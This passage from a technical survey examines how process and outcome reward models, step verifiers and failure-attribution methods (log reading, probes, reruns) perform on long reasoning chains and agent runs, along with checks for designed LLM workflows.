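In the proof, the variances of the step errors add up to at least σ²T. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough for their errors to cancel, and each such pair reduces the total by at most 2ρ. The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the length of the chain.

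Suppose σ² is 0.01, so that a typical estimate is about 10% too high or too low, and errors at different steps don't tend to cancel. For ten steps, the typical error in the logarithm of the product is at least 0.32, so the product is off by a factor of about 1.4. For 200 steps, the error is at least 1.41, a factor of about 4. A generative PRM does worse under these assumptions because sampling its written analyses adds noise at every step.

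An ORM makes one estimate for the whole chain. If the variance of its error is at most τ² and its average squared bias is β², its expected squared error is at most τ² + β², a bound that doesn't include T. But the theorem assumes that τ² doesn't depend on T. A long chain could well be harder for an ORM too, so the contrast between the two bounds results partly from this assumption. The theorem also applies to the product of the step scores, whereas the experiments used their minimum.

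Correlation between a verifier's mistakes has opposite effects in this theorem and in the false-alarm calculation. It reduces the share of faultless chains that contain a false alarm, but it makes the errors in a product of step scores reinforce each other. With perfectly correlated noise, the squared error grows with T².

To test the prediction, Lee and colleagues grouped chains by length, from one or two steps up to 14 to 162 steps, and measured how well each verifier judged the final answer. Both PRMs declined considerably relative to the ORMs as chains grew longer. The researchers also correlated the average chain length in each subject with each verifier's gain over a majority vote. The correlations were 0.32 for the score-only ORM and 0.40 for the generative one, against −0.06 and −0.61 for the corresponding PRMs. With only 14 subjects, only the last correlation is clearly distinguishable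 from zero. The results by length are better evidence, but they show little about chains of 100 steps because the longest group includes everything from 14 to 162 steps.

### Chains that recover from an error

Suppose a verifier scores the line y − 1 = 8 at 0.05, and the model then corrects that line and goes on to find 17. Neither the minimum nor the product of the step scores can exceed 0.05, however good the other steps are. Both rules therefore treat an error as unrecoverable, as most PRM training does.

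Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. Both kinds of PRM were particularly bad at accepting these solutions. Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs had learned the no-recovery assumption more thoroughly. To check that the ORMs weren't only recognising right answers, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains. The ORMs' scores dropped sharply, so they did use the reasoning.

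This is weaker evidence about recovery than it looks. A solution can reach the right answer because a second mistake cancels the first, as in the earlier example with y − 1 = 18. A PRM that rejects such a solution is right about the reasoning. Also, for mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained their ORMs to reject any solution with a wrong step, even if its answer was right. The ORMs can't have learned from those labels to reward recovery, so some other difference between the models must explain at least part of their advantage.

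Yang and colleagues tested recovery directly. They collected solutions that all had the right answer, some without errors and some in which the model made a mistake and corrected it. The table shows how often three PRMs judged the solutions correct.

| PRM | No errors | Errors that the model corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 79% | 27% |

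They then trained a PRM on labels that allow for recovery from earlier mistakes, under a propagation rule much like the one in AgentProcessBench. They scored each candidate by its final step alone, so an early mistake didn't have to count against it. Choosing among 64 candidates, the new PRM reached 81.6% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best of the others. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, it solved eight, the same number as the Math-Shepherd PRM.

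Models often reconsider their reasoning, but they recover from errors less often than this would suggest. Liao and colleagues gave models a nearly complete line of reasoning as their first step, with only its answer changed, by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then solved 28.5% of the problems, down from 94.8% with a correct first step, and Qwen3-8B solved 37.0%, down from 71.4%. On a separate benchmark of flawed first steps that they built, the drop was at most 11.4%, so recovery depends heavily on the kind of error. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models recheck an answer, they mostly confirm it.

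A verifier also can't assume that an error has been fixed just because the chain includes a phrase like "wait, that's wrong." *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread in long reasoning, found that when models reflected on errors in their first solution, they truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases and made fake corrections in 32.4%.

Researchers have suggested two ways to treat an error that the model later corrected. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it, even when the final answer is right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* outlines a scheme that removes retracted material and judges only the derivation still in use. The first would leave y − 1 = 8 marked as an error, and the second would delete the line and pass the solution. Deletion works for algebra, where a retracted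 line has no lasting effect, but it works less well for an agent that has already emailed the wrong list of trial arms to a colleague.

### Long chains missing from the training data

Generative PRMs have another problem with length. As described earlier, developers keep a written analysis for training only if its step verdicts match the labels up to the first error. Suppose the model writing the analyses agrees with the label on 95% of steps. An analysis of five sound steps then passes the filter 77% of the time, compared with 36% for 20 steps and 5% for 60 steps. The filter therefore removes most of the long chains.

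In the wider test, Lee and colleagues kept 28% of chains for the generative PRM and 51% for the generative ORM, whose analyses have to match only one label. They compared chain lengths in the training data and the test using the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which one set of lengths must shift to match the other. The distance was 0.2 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM and 3.1 for the generative PRM, reaching 12.7 for the latter in engineering. The generative PRM also gained less over a majority vote in subjects where the distance was larger (correlation −0.63).

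When Lee and colleagues relaxed the filter, the share of surviving chains rose to 45.5% and the distance fell to 2.0, but accuracy with 16 candidates rose by only 0.6 points. The remaining shift may still matter, but this experiment gives little reason to think that losing long chains to the filter explains most of the generative PRM's weakness.

### A benchmark on which PRMs held steady

DeltaBench, which He, Li and colleagues introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (February 2025), seems to contradict these findings. It contains 1,236 long responses by reasoning models to questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, with an average length of 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs of each response into sections, 16 on average, each covering one subtask. Annotators with postgraduate degrees then marked the sections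 that contained errors.

He and colleagues asked language models to read a whole response and list its faulty sections. PRMs instead scored each section, and a section counted as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below that PRM's average over the dataset. The best prompted model, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8, averaged over responses, and the best PRM had 29.2. The prompted models did markedly worse on responses of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000, while the PRMs stayed about the same. The researchers attribute the PRMs' stability to judging one section at a time.

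All these models are old, and newer ones may handle length better. The comparison is still useful because it involves no combined score. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of faulty steps and flags 2% of sound ones, whatever the length of the chain. In a ten-step chain with one faulty step, it makes 0.8 correct flags and 0.18 false ones on average. In a 200-step chain with 20 faulty steps, it makes 16 correct flags and 3.6 false ones. It catches the same share of faults in both chains, and the same share of its flags are correct, so a measure like DeltaBench's would look stable. Yet the same verifier flags at least one step in 18% of faultless ten-step chains and in 98% of faultless 200-step chains. PRMs can therefore hold steady in one study and decline in the other without contradiction.

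The stability also depends on how many faults a long chain contains. If the 200-step chain has only one, the verifier raises on average about four false flags and 0.8 correct ones, so only 17% of its flags are correct.

The decline of the prompted models is consistent with the success of the generative ORM. Both read the whole chain, but the ORM gives only one verdict, while the prompted models had to locate every fault. The task matters a great deal. The model o1-mini easily beat every PRM on ProcessBench but scored only 19.9 on DeltaBench, although the two benchmarks measure different things.

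DeltaBench can also be used to test the minimum rule, which uses the lowest step score as the score for the whole chain. For the best PRM, the lowest-scoring section contained an error in 49% of responses, compared with 13% and 9% for two PRMs built on Llama 3.1. With either of those two models, the minimum rule would usually have based the chain's score on a section without an error.

### From single responses to runs

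Both studies judged single responses, and Lee and colleagues explicitly excluded tool use, so applying either study's results to runs of many calls is an inference. The false-alarm formula carries over easily because it needs only an error rate and a number of steps. The theorem about products is harder to apply because it assumes that success requires every step to be correct. A fruitless search usually does little harm to an agent's run, so the run's chance of success is not the product of each step's chance of being correct.

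Developers can learn from finished runs which sequences of scores signal failure, instead of choosing a rule in advance. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents. For each new run, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one, using a simple statistical model for each step. An early low score needn't signal failure if successful runs often contain one too.

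The system checks this ratio after every step, which would normally cause more false alarms. To prevent that, Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, and set the alarm threshold near the top of those values. Because each run contributes only its maximum, the steps don't have to be independent and the runs don't have to be equally long.

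The method requires at least 59 successful runs to give 95% confidence that no more than 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest value that any of them reached. Sadhuka and colleagues report that, across six datasets and three agents, the method controls false alarms better and detects more failures than the verifier's scores alone. On one dataset, stopping doubtful runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

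The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, so a threshold set on runs of 20 steps carries no guarantee for tasks that take 200. An alarm means that the run will probably fail, but doesn't identify the step responsible.

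## Finding the step that made a run fail

A developer who has been warned that a run will fail still needs to know which step to repair. A verifier that labels every step can suggest the first one it marks wrong, but locating a fault is harder than classifying steps. Suppose the first error in a ten-step run is at step 7, and a verifier labels every step correctly except for a false alarm at step 2. Its labels are 90% accurate, but they point the developer to step 2 instead of step 7.

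### Short chains with known errors

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, measured this gap on chains whose first error they planted themselves. They started from a final conclusion and worked backwards to facts that support it, while a symbolic prover (a program that checks whether a statement follows from others) confirmed each step. Then they picked a step and corrupted its conclusion with an error suited to the step's logical rule. The prover recomputed all later steps as if the corrupted conclusion were true, so the chain stayed coherent after the error. They discarded the chain if the prover found that the corrupted conclusion did follow from the earlier steps. They then translated the correct and faulty chains into prose with the same names and background story.

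One chain about a person called London ends with a rule that exactly one of two statements is true: London grew up near the sea, or London learned to navigate by sound. Earlier steps have ruled out a childhood near the sea, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The faulty chain applies the rule as if the statements had to be both true or both false, and concludes that London did not learn to navigate by sound.

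The method uses 11 types of error, some of them debatable. About 6% of the training chains contain a sound step that repeats an earlier one, and another 4% skip a derivation that a careful reader could supply. The prover cannot reject these conclusions as unsupported, so Chi and Wang check the order and structure of the steps instead. A verifier that follows Balcan and colleagues' definition would accept the repeated step.

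Chi and Wang tested five general models on 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on all steps | Accuracy on the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.941 | 0.825 |
| GPT-5 | 0.866 | 0.575 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.608 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | 0.479 | 0.160 |

Kimi-K2.5 classified steps slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 but found the first error less than a third as often. To find an error at step 5, a model has to judge all five steps correctly. If its mistakes were independent and it judged 94.1% of steps correctly, it would do so 74% of the time. The first-error scores probably rest on fewer than 100 chains, because a score of 0.825 would fit 33 out of 40 but can't come from exactly 100. On real agent runs, the best evaluator in AgentProcessBench had step-classification and first-error scores about 16 points apart.

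Verifiers trained on these chains did not transfer well to mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B averaged an F1 of 4.1 on ProcessBench before training, 10.0 after 5,000 synthetic examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The Math-Shepherd verifier had scored 31.5 on the same benchmark in 2024.

The gains on logic tasks are also uncertain. The trained Llama verifier chose correct answers from eight candidates 59.1% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% for the untrained model. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for a majority vote, but the seven scores they list for it average 60.9%, which would put it above the trained verifier. Training a verifier on exact error positions therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work well elsewhere.

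### Three definitions of the failing step

In a logical chain, an error at one step undermines whatever depends on it. An agent's run can contain mistakes that don't affect the outcome and others that the agent could still fix, so "the step that made the run fail" has several meanings.

- The first wrong step is the earliest step that is wrong given everything before it.
- The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.
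- The point of no return is the earliest step after which every continuation fails.

The following invented run on the drowning question shows how they differ. At the start, the agent has already found the five relevant paragraphs, including one about the dog bite video, and its chance of success is 0.70.

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that the trial had 220 participants, when the paper gives 200 | 0.70 |
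| 2 | Lists the drowning video as the only trial arm | 0.20 |
| 3 | Drafts the answer "no placebo" from that list | 0.10 |
| 4 | Submits the answer through a form that allows no changes | 0 |

Step 1 is the first wrong step, but correcting the number of participants wouldn't change the answer about the placebo. Step 2 is decisive, because an agent with both videos on its list would probably answer correctly. Step 3 is correct given the list. Step 4 is the point of no return, because until then the agent might reread the paragraphs and notice the second video.

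Rerunning can test two of these definitions. To test whether step 2 is decisive, a developer replaces its output with the full list, lets the agent continue, and compares the results with those of unchanged reruns. The developer needs a correction to insert, and a different correction might have a different effect. To test the point of no return, the developer restarts the unchanged agent after each step and counts how many runs succeed. Rerunning can't identify the first wrong step. It can show that the mistake in step 1 was harmless, but someone has to compare the output with the paper to know that it was a mistake.

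The term "point of no return" has two meanings. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a particular agent and its remaining budget of steps. A point qualifies if rerunning the agent from there shows, with 95% confidence, that its chance of success is at most 15%. For example, if all 24 reruns from a point fail, the upper limit on that chance is about 10%. By this standard, all 47 failed runs in the paper's main study had such a point.

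*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* instead looks for the first change to a customer database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task.

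### Who&When

Researchers have mostly looked for the decisive step by reading logs. Who&When (2025), the benchmark that introduced this task for multi-agent systems, contains failure logs from 127 systems. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 of the logs came from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, and the other 58 from Magentic-One. It also reports that the CaptainAgent logs have at most ten turns, while the Magentic-One logs average 52 and have up to 130.

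The benchmark's annotators named one responsible agent and one decisive step for each failure. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*), the decisive step in the benchmark is the earliest one whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. Nobody reran the systems to check this, so the labels are the annotators' judgements of what would have happened.

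The benchmark tests the three ways of reading a log that Chen and colleagues also tried: all at once, step by step, and by repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake. The figures below are for a 52-step log with steps of equal length.

1. Reading the whole log takes one call and one reading of 52 steps.

2. Reading step by step, and stopping at the first step the judge calls decisive, takes up to 52 calls. If each call includes all the earlier steps, the judge reads up to 1,378 steps' worth of text.

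3. Searching by halves takes about six calls. If each call contains only the part still under consideration, the judge reads about 104 steps' worth of text.

Judging steps one at a time has the false-alarm problem described earlier. A judge that wrongly stops at 2% of sound steps has a 60% chance of reaching an error at step 26. In a binary search, one wrong choice permanently rules out the step that caused the failure. If each of six choices is right 85% of the time, the search succeeds 38% of the time. Reading the whole log at once avoids both problems, but the judge has to pick out one step from a long text.

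The best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* lists step accuracies from the original paper of 25.5% for the CaptainAgent logs and 8.8% for the Magentic-One logs. Their average, weighted by the number of logs, would be about 20%, so the 14.2% must come from a different setting. Finding the agent is easier partly because a log has far fewer agents than steps, and a judge can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent.

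### Newer models and their internal states

Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the ProcessBench team) tested 12 models on part of Who&When. The table gives some of the results with plain prompting.

| Model | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs |
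|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 12.7% | 46.4% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 CaptainAgent logs and 28 Magentic-One logs. On the longer Magentic-One logs, Opus 4.8 therefore beat Opus 5 by one run. Qwen2.5-7B named the right agent in 13 of those 28 runs but never found the right step.

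Zheng and colleagues then asked whether small models hold more information about the failing step than their answers contain. They ran each log through a model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of every step. Using labelled runs from the benchmark, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score each step from its activations. The highest-scoring step is the probe's prediction of the failing step.

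They also improved the answers by changing the models' internal computation, a method they call grafting. A transformer's attention heads determine which parts of the text influence the next word. The researchers found some heads whose attention often fell on the labelled failing step, and others that strongly influenced the step number in the answer. During a test, the first group votes on which step failed, and the method pushes the second group towards the step that wins. Labelled runs are needed only to choose the heads.

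The table averages step accuracy over the seven open models, which have at most 7 billion parameters. For prompting, it uses the best of three strategies for each model.

| Method | CaptainAgent logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| Grafting | 31.1% | 21.4% |
| Linear probe | 42.6% | 24.0% |

Grafting found more failing steps than the best prompt for every model on both sets of logs. It was not always better at identifying the agent responsible. For Qwen2.5-7B on the Magentic-One logs, grafting identified the correct agent 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the best prompt.

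Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the failure than their outputs show. This is plausible, but the probe, unlike the prompted model, was trained on the benchmark's labels. It could have learned which kinds of steps annotators tend to blame rather than what caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that simple cues can predict the labels in such benchmarks. Training a probe on one benchmark and testing it on another would give better evidence.

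The team also saw no clear trend with model capability and called the closed models' advantage on the longer logs modest. Their results don't really support that. The closed models found 25% to 39% of the failing steps in those logs, while the open ones found at most 11%. On the CaptainAgent logs, with plain prompting, three of the five closed models beat the best probe of a small model.

### Changing a step and running again

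Even a skilled reader cannot establish from a log alone that a step caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a causal claim needs an intervention, which involves restoring the agent's earlier state, changing only the factor being tested, letting the agent continue, and comparing the results.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can replace an action, a tool result or part of the history, or switch to another model from a given step onwards. It can also resample a step, which means that the same model decides again from the same state and everything after that step is rerun. Because the model's choices are partly random, the software repeats each change many times and compares how often the runs fail.

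Resampling can make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure. In the invented run above, the mistake in step 1 doesn't matter, but resampling step 1 would still succeed 70% of the time because the agent also gets a new attempt at step 2. Resampling would also succeed 70% of the time at step 2, 20% at step 3 and 10% at step 4. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still has a clear effect. In this run that is step 4, where the agent could still have reread the paragraphs instead of submitting. The rule finds where the agent committed itself to failure, which is closer to the point of no return than to the decisive step.

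Some runs fail only because the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose an agent overlooks the dog bite video and later skips a check that would have caught the omission. Correcting either step would make the run succeed, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah also estimates Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of which other steps are held fixed and which are resampled. In an artificial case where the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, those steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about zero. Shah validated both methods only on artificial cases with known causes.

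#### How many reruns

A success rate p estimated from n reruns has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.08 for a rate of 0.30 and 32 reruns. The difference between the rates before and after a step combines two such errors. With 32 reruns on each side of the step, a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 is fairly clear, because the standard error of the difference is 0.11. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 needs about 196 reruns on each side to reach twice its standard error.

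Shen and colleagues made this kind of measurement on 47 failed runs of an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. The runs came from real coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. To save computing, they first restarted each run eight times from points five to ten steps apart. They then searched between neighbouring points with clearly different success rates, and made 32 reruns on both sides of the largest drop in success rate they had located. The procedure took about 331 reruns per failed run, including about 55 to test labels from language models.

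The researchers take the step with the largest drop in the chance of success as the decisive step, which avoids writing a correction. On one bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Reruns from before that step succeeded 9 times out of 32, and none from after it did. But in 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. When the researchers simulated their own procedure without the label tests, it recovered the exact step in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%.

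The researchers also had four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, label the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 162 labels matched the measured decisive step. The researchers restarted the agent before and after 95 of the labelled steps, usually 16 times on each side. The success rate didn't fall at 64 of these steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. A fall of 0.1 is easy to miss with 16 reruns, so some of the 64 may have had a small effect. The first mistake also isn't always the decisive step, because it can be harmless, as in step 1 of the drowning run.

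The distinction matters when a system uses a label to decide where to restart. Shen and colleagues estimated that the success rate would rise from 44% to 57% if the system restarted failing runs at the point where a fresh start had become clearly better than continuing. Restarting at the judges' labels lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points, partly because the GPT-6 judges found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. In 240 actual restarts from the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. Finding those points had taken hundreds of reruns, so the method is more useful for testing signals that take less compute than for rescuing individual runs.

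#### When the past cannot be restored

All this assumes that a rerun starts from the same state the agent was in. Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands and compared every result with the log. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs, and the others contained output that changed between executions.

A restored copy of a saved state can look exact and still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in an environment whose tools failed at random, then restored them from byte-identical snapshots. Nine of the 24 continuations diverged from the original at a 5% tool failure rate, and 20 diverged at a 20% rate. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots omitted the position in the random number stream that determined when tools failed, and restoring that position removed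 the divergence. The final outcomes were all the same, and the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it remains unclear how often such differences would change a conclusion about an agent.

Actions that affect the outside world are a more serious limit. A developer can restore a container's files but can't undo an email or a promise already made to a customer. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and demonstrates the method with simulated ones, while Shen and colleagues ran their agents without network access. A simulated mailbox makes reruns possible, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

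Editing the agent's history does not undo its actions either. If the agent saved the one-item list of trial arms to a file, correcting the list in its history leaves the file wrong. A rerun from there measures the effect of correcting the history while the file is still wrong. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developer has to restart from a point before the agent wrote the file, or correct the file as well.

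Researchers can also create failures on purpose. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs that researchers made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the changes that turned success into failure. The position of the inserted error is certain, but the error may not have caused the failure. If the agent would have succeeded only 60% of the time from that point without the error, a single continuation would fail 40% of the time even after a harmless change.

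*AgenTracer* used replay and inserted errors to label training data. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Who&When. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed change makes the failed run succeed. Under this scoring, advice to reread the paragraphs before step 4 of the drowning run could earn full credit, even though the mistake was at step 2.

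### Comparing scores across datasets

Whether a step accuracy of 30% is good depends on the dataset. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a ten-step run but 2% of the time in a 52-step run. If the failing step tends to be in the same place, a rule that ignores the run's content can do much better than a random guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* compares three such rules, which always pick the first, middle or last step respectively, with methods that use the content. The last column gives the best published result the paper lists for Who&When, and the result of the method the paper tests for the other datasets.

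| Dataset | Best fixed rule | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail (Llama 8B agent) | Last step | 96% | 12% |
| τ-bench, airline (Llama 8B agent) | Last step | 88% | 53% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent logs | First step | 16% | 52% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One logs | Last step | 12% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Middle step | 5% | 3% |

The 53% on the airline tasks is far below the score from always naming the last step, although it looks about as good as the 52% on the CaptainAgent logs. The original Who&When result of 8.8% on the Magentic-One logs was also below the score from a fixed rule on those logs.

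The τ-bench figures mostly reflect a labelling convention. When an agent gave up and no action had made success impossible, the researchers labelled the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end of the run. When they scored only failures with a decisive step that replay could verify, the accuracy of the fixed rules fell to about chance. Much of a Mistral judge's apparent weakness came from using a different definition of the failing step. When the researchers explained the convention to it, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

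The source of the errors can change which method performs better. AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes inserted errors with ones that agents made on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj overall, because it did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. A different mix of the two could have given either method the higher score.

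## Checking each call in a designed workflow

A failing step in an agent's run is hard to find partly because the agent chooses its own actions, so nobody knows in advance what each step should do. In a fixed workflow, such as the three-call drowning run, every call has a known purpose, and the developer can write a separate check for each. Of all processes with many calls, fixed workflows should therefore suit step-by-step checking best.

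### Iterated decomposition

In 2023 Reppert and colleagues described a routine for building such workflows, which they call iterated decomposition.

1. Split the task into a few calls. For the placebo question, one call finds the most relevant paragraph and another answers from it.
2. Run the workflow on papers for which people have already written the right answers.
3. Score the final answers.
4. For each wrong answer, open the trace and find the call that failed.
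5. Improve that call, for example by splitting it further, giving it more text or rewriting its prompt. Then go back to step 2.

The fourth step requires a trace that a person can read. The team built an open-source viewer, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which records the inputs and outputs of each function in a Python program, even in runs with thousands of calls. A developer can follow the calls as a tree or list all calls to one function in a table. Opening a call shows its source code and its exact prompt, with colours marking the text that the program inserted. If the third drowning call returns "no placebo", the developer can see that the inserted list has only one arm.

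For the placebo task, the team started from the method Elicit used at the time. A small model ranked the paper's paragraphs, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered from the top one. The traces of the 14 misclassified trials showed that in ten, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the answering call did not identify one. For a trial of vitamin C, the chosen paragraph compared results for the vitamin C and placebo groups, but the description of the placebo (dextrose in water) was elsewhere in the paper.

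The team's new version used two methods to reach its answer. The first listed the trial arms and checked whether any looked like a placebo. The second checked each paragraph separately and combined the results.

### Three case studies

Besides the placebo task, the team worked on two others. The participant flow task was to identify the trials in a paper and their arms, and to describe how well the participants in each arm kept to the treatment (adherence). The third task used QASPER, a set of questions about natural language processing papers. The table gives accuracy on test items the team had not used for development.

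| Task | Items | Starting method | Final workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the trials | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Name the arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. A simple program that searched for words such as "open-label" and "placebo" was right about 94% of the trials in the first row. It described only 10% of the placebos correctly, so the workflow's advantage was in the descriptions, where it got eight more of the 20 trials right. For adherence, the papers contained relevant information about only 56 of the 135 arms. Always answering "not mentioned" would therefore have scored 59%, better than the starting method and only 11 points below the final one.

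The results on QASPER are the best evidence that the gains weren't specific to one set of papers. The team didn't develop its methods on QASPER questions. It took the best method from the participant-flow task, gave it examples from QASPER, and found that the methods it tried ranked in the same order as before.

The traces were also useful when the final answer was right. They showed that nearly all of the improvement in detecting placebos came from asking about each paragraph. Whenever the other route found a likely placebo arm, it also answered that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, and so it returned "unclear". In one example, the placebo came in a bottle identical to the drug's, yet the call answered that participants could tell. The paragraph route got the right answer, so checking only that answer would have missed the faulty call.

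A developer can measure how much a call matters by replacing its output with the correct output. In the adherence task, the starting method made 64 errors, and 51 of them were false claims that the paper didn't mention adherence. In all 51, the answering call had received a paragraph that didn't mention it. When the team supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. Most of the problem was therefore in selecting the paragraphs, but nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong even with the right text.

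Improving a call doesn't always improve the workflow. The team added a call that reread the selected paragraphs and dropped those it considered unnecessary. For naming trials, this call raised the share of selected paragraphs that were relevant from 14% to 29% and the accuracy of the answers from 55% to 60%. But it lowered accuracy from 78% to 70% for arms and from 61% to 54% for adherence. The kinds of error also change as a workflow improves, so checks written for earlier errors might miss new ones. In the final version, false claims of "not mentioned" fell from 51 to 18, but answers given when the paper had no information rose from 6 to 12.

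In all three studies, a developer did the checking and had the right answers. For the placebo and participant-flow tasks, those answers came from two paid workers, who each wrote one, and a member of Ought's staff, who reviewed both and often made substantial changes. Checking with the answers in hand is a good way to build a workflow. Reppert and colleagues expected language models to take over the diagnosis eventually, but their case studies don't show that a model could find the failing call while processing a new paper.

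### Tests, assertions and narrow questions

A developer who knows what a call should do can check it with tests and assertions. A test runs the call on saved inputs with known outputs, such as ten papers whose trial arms somebody has already listed. The developer repeats the test whenever the prompt or the model changes. An assertion is a condition that a program checks during a real run without having the right answer, for example that the name of each arm appears in the paragraphs. If the condition fails, the workflow can repeat the call or stop.

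In 2023, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adapted three workflows designed for paid online workers to use gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that is now obsolete, and learned which checks were useful. In the original workflow for shortening text, workers checked whether each edit was grammatical and kept the meaning. The model's grammar was mostly fine, but it made mistakes that people would have avoided through common sense. It proposed replacements for phrases that weren't in the text, altered quotations, and sometimes returned a longer version. The researchers added code to check that the phrase existed, that no quotation had changed, and that the replacement was shorter.

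They also found that a general question about quality was too open-ended for the model. The original story-writing workflow asked workers to vote for the best suggestion for improving a draft. The model's suggestions were often generic, such as adding more detail, and repeated earlier ones. The researchers therefore added three narrow questions before the vote.

- Does the suggestion overlap with an earlier one?
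- Has the story already implemented it?
- Is it worded as a suggestion, or is it new text for the story?

Of 100 suggestions they classified, 57 passed all three checks.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues considered program checks the most reliable kind, though few tasks allow them. When the taxonomy workflow produced categories that were too broad, rewording the prompt didn't help, but a program that deleted category names containing "and", "or", commas or slashes did. But a program can also reliably apply the wrong rule. In the story workflow, one program rejected any edit more than 1.5 times as long as the original text. This excluded many richly descriptive passages, and sometimes every edit.

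The model's judgements were worse when it was shown several earlier suggestions at once, or the whole story when the question didn't require it. There is also evidence that verifiers of long runs often fail because they lack context. These findings can both be true because the amount of context a check needs depends on its question. A verifier needs only the list of arms and the five paragraphs to check that every listed arm appears in them, but it needs the whole paper to check that no arm is missing.

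These lessons came from trial and error, and the researchers didn't measure how accurate the checks were. They describe some findings as anecdotal, including the model's difficulty noticing when an edit had changed the meaning. They also expected the advice about context to need reviewing as models improved. The case for program checks should hold up better, since they work equally well whatever model wrote the output. The 2026 verifier by Xu and colleagues still relies on such checks.

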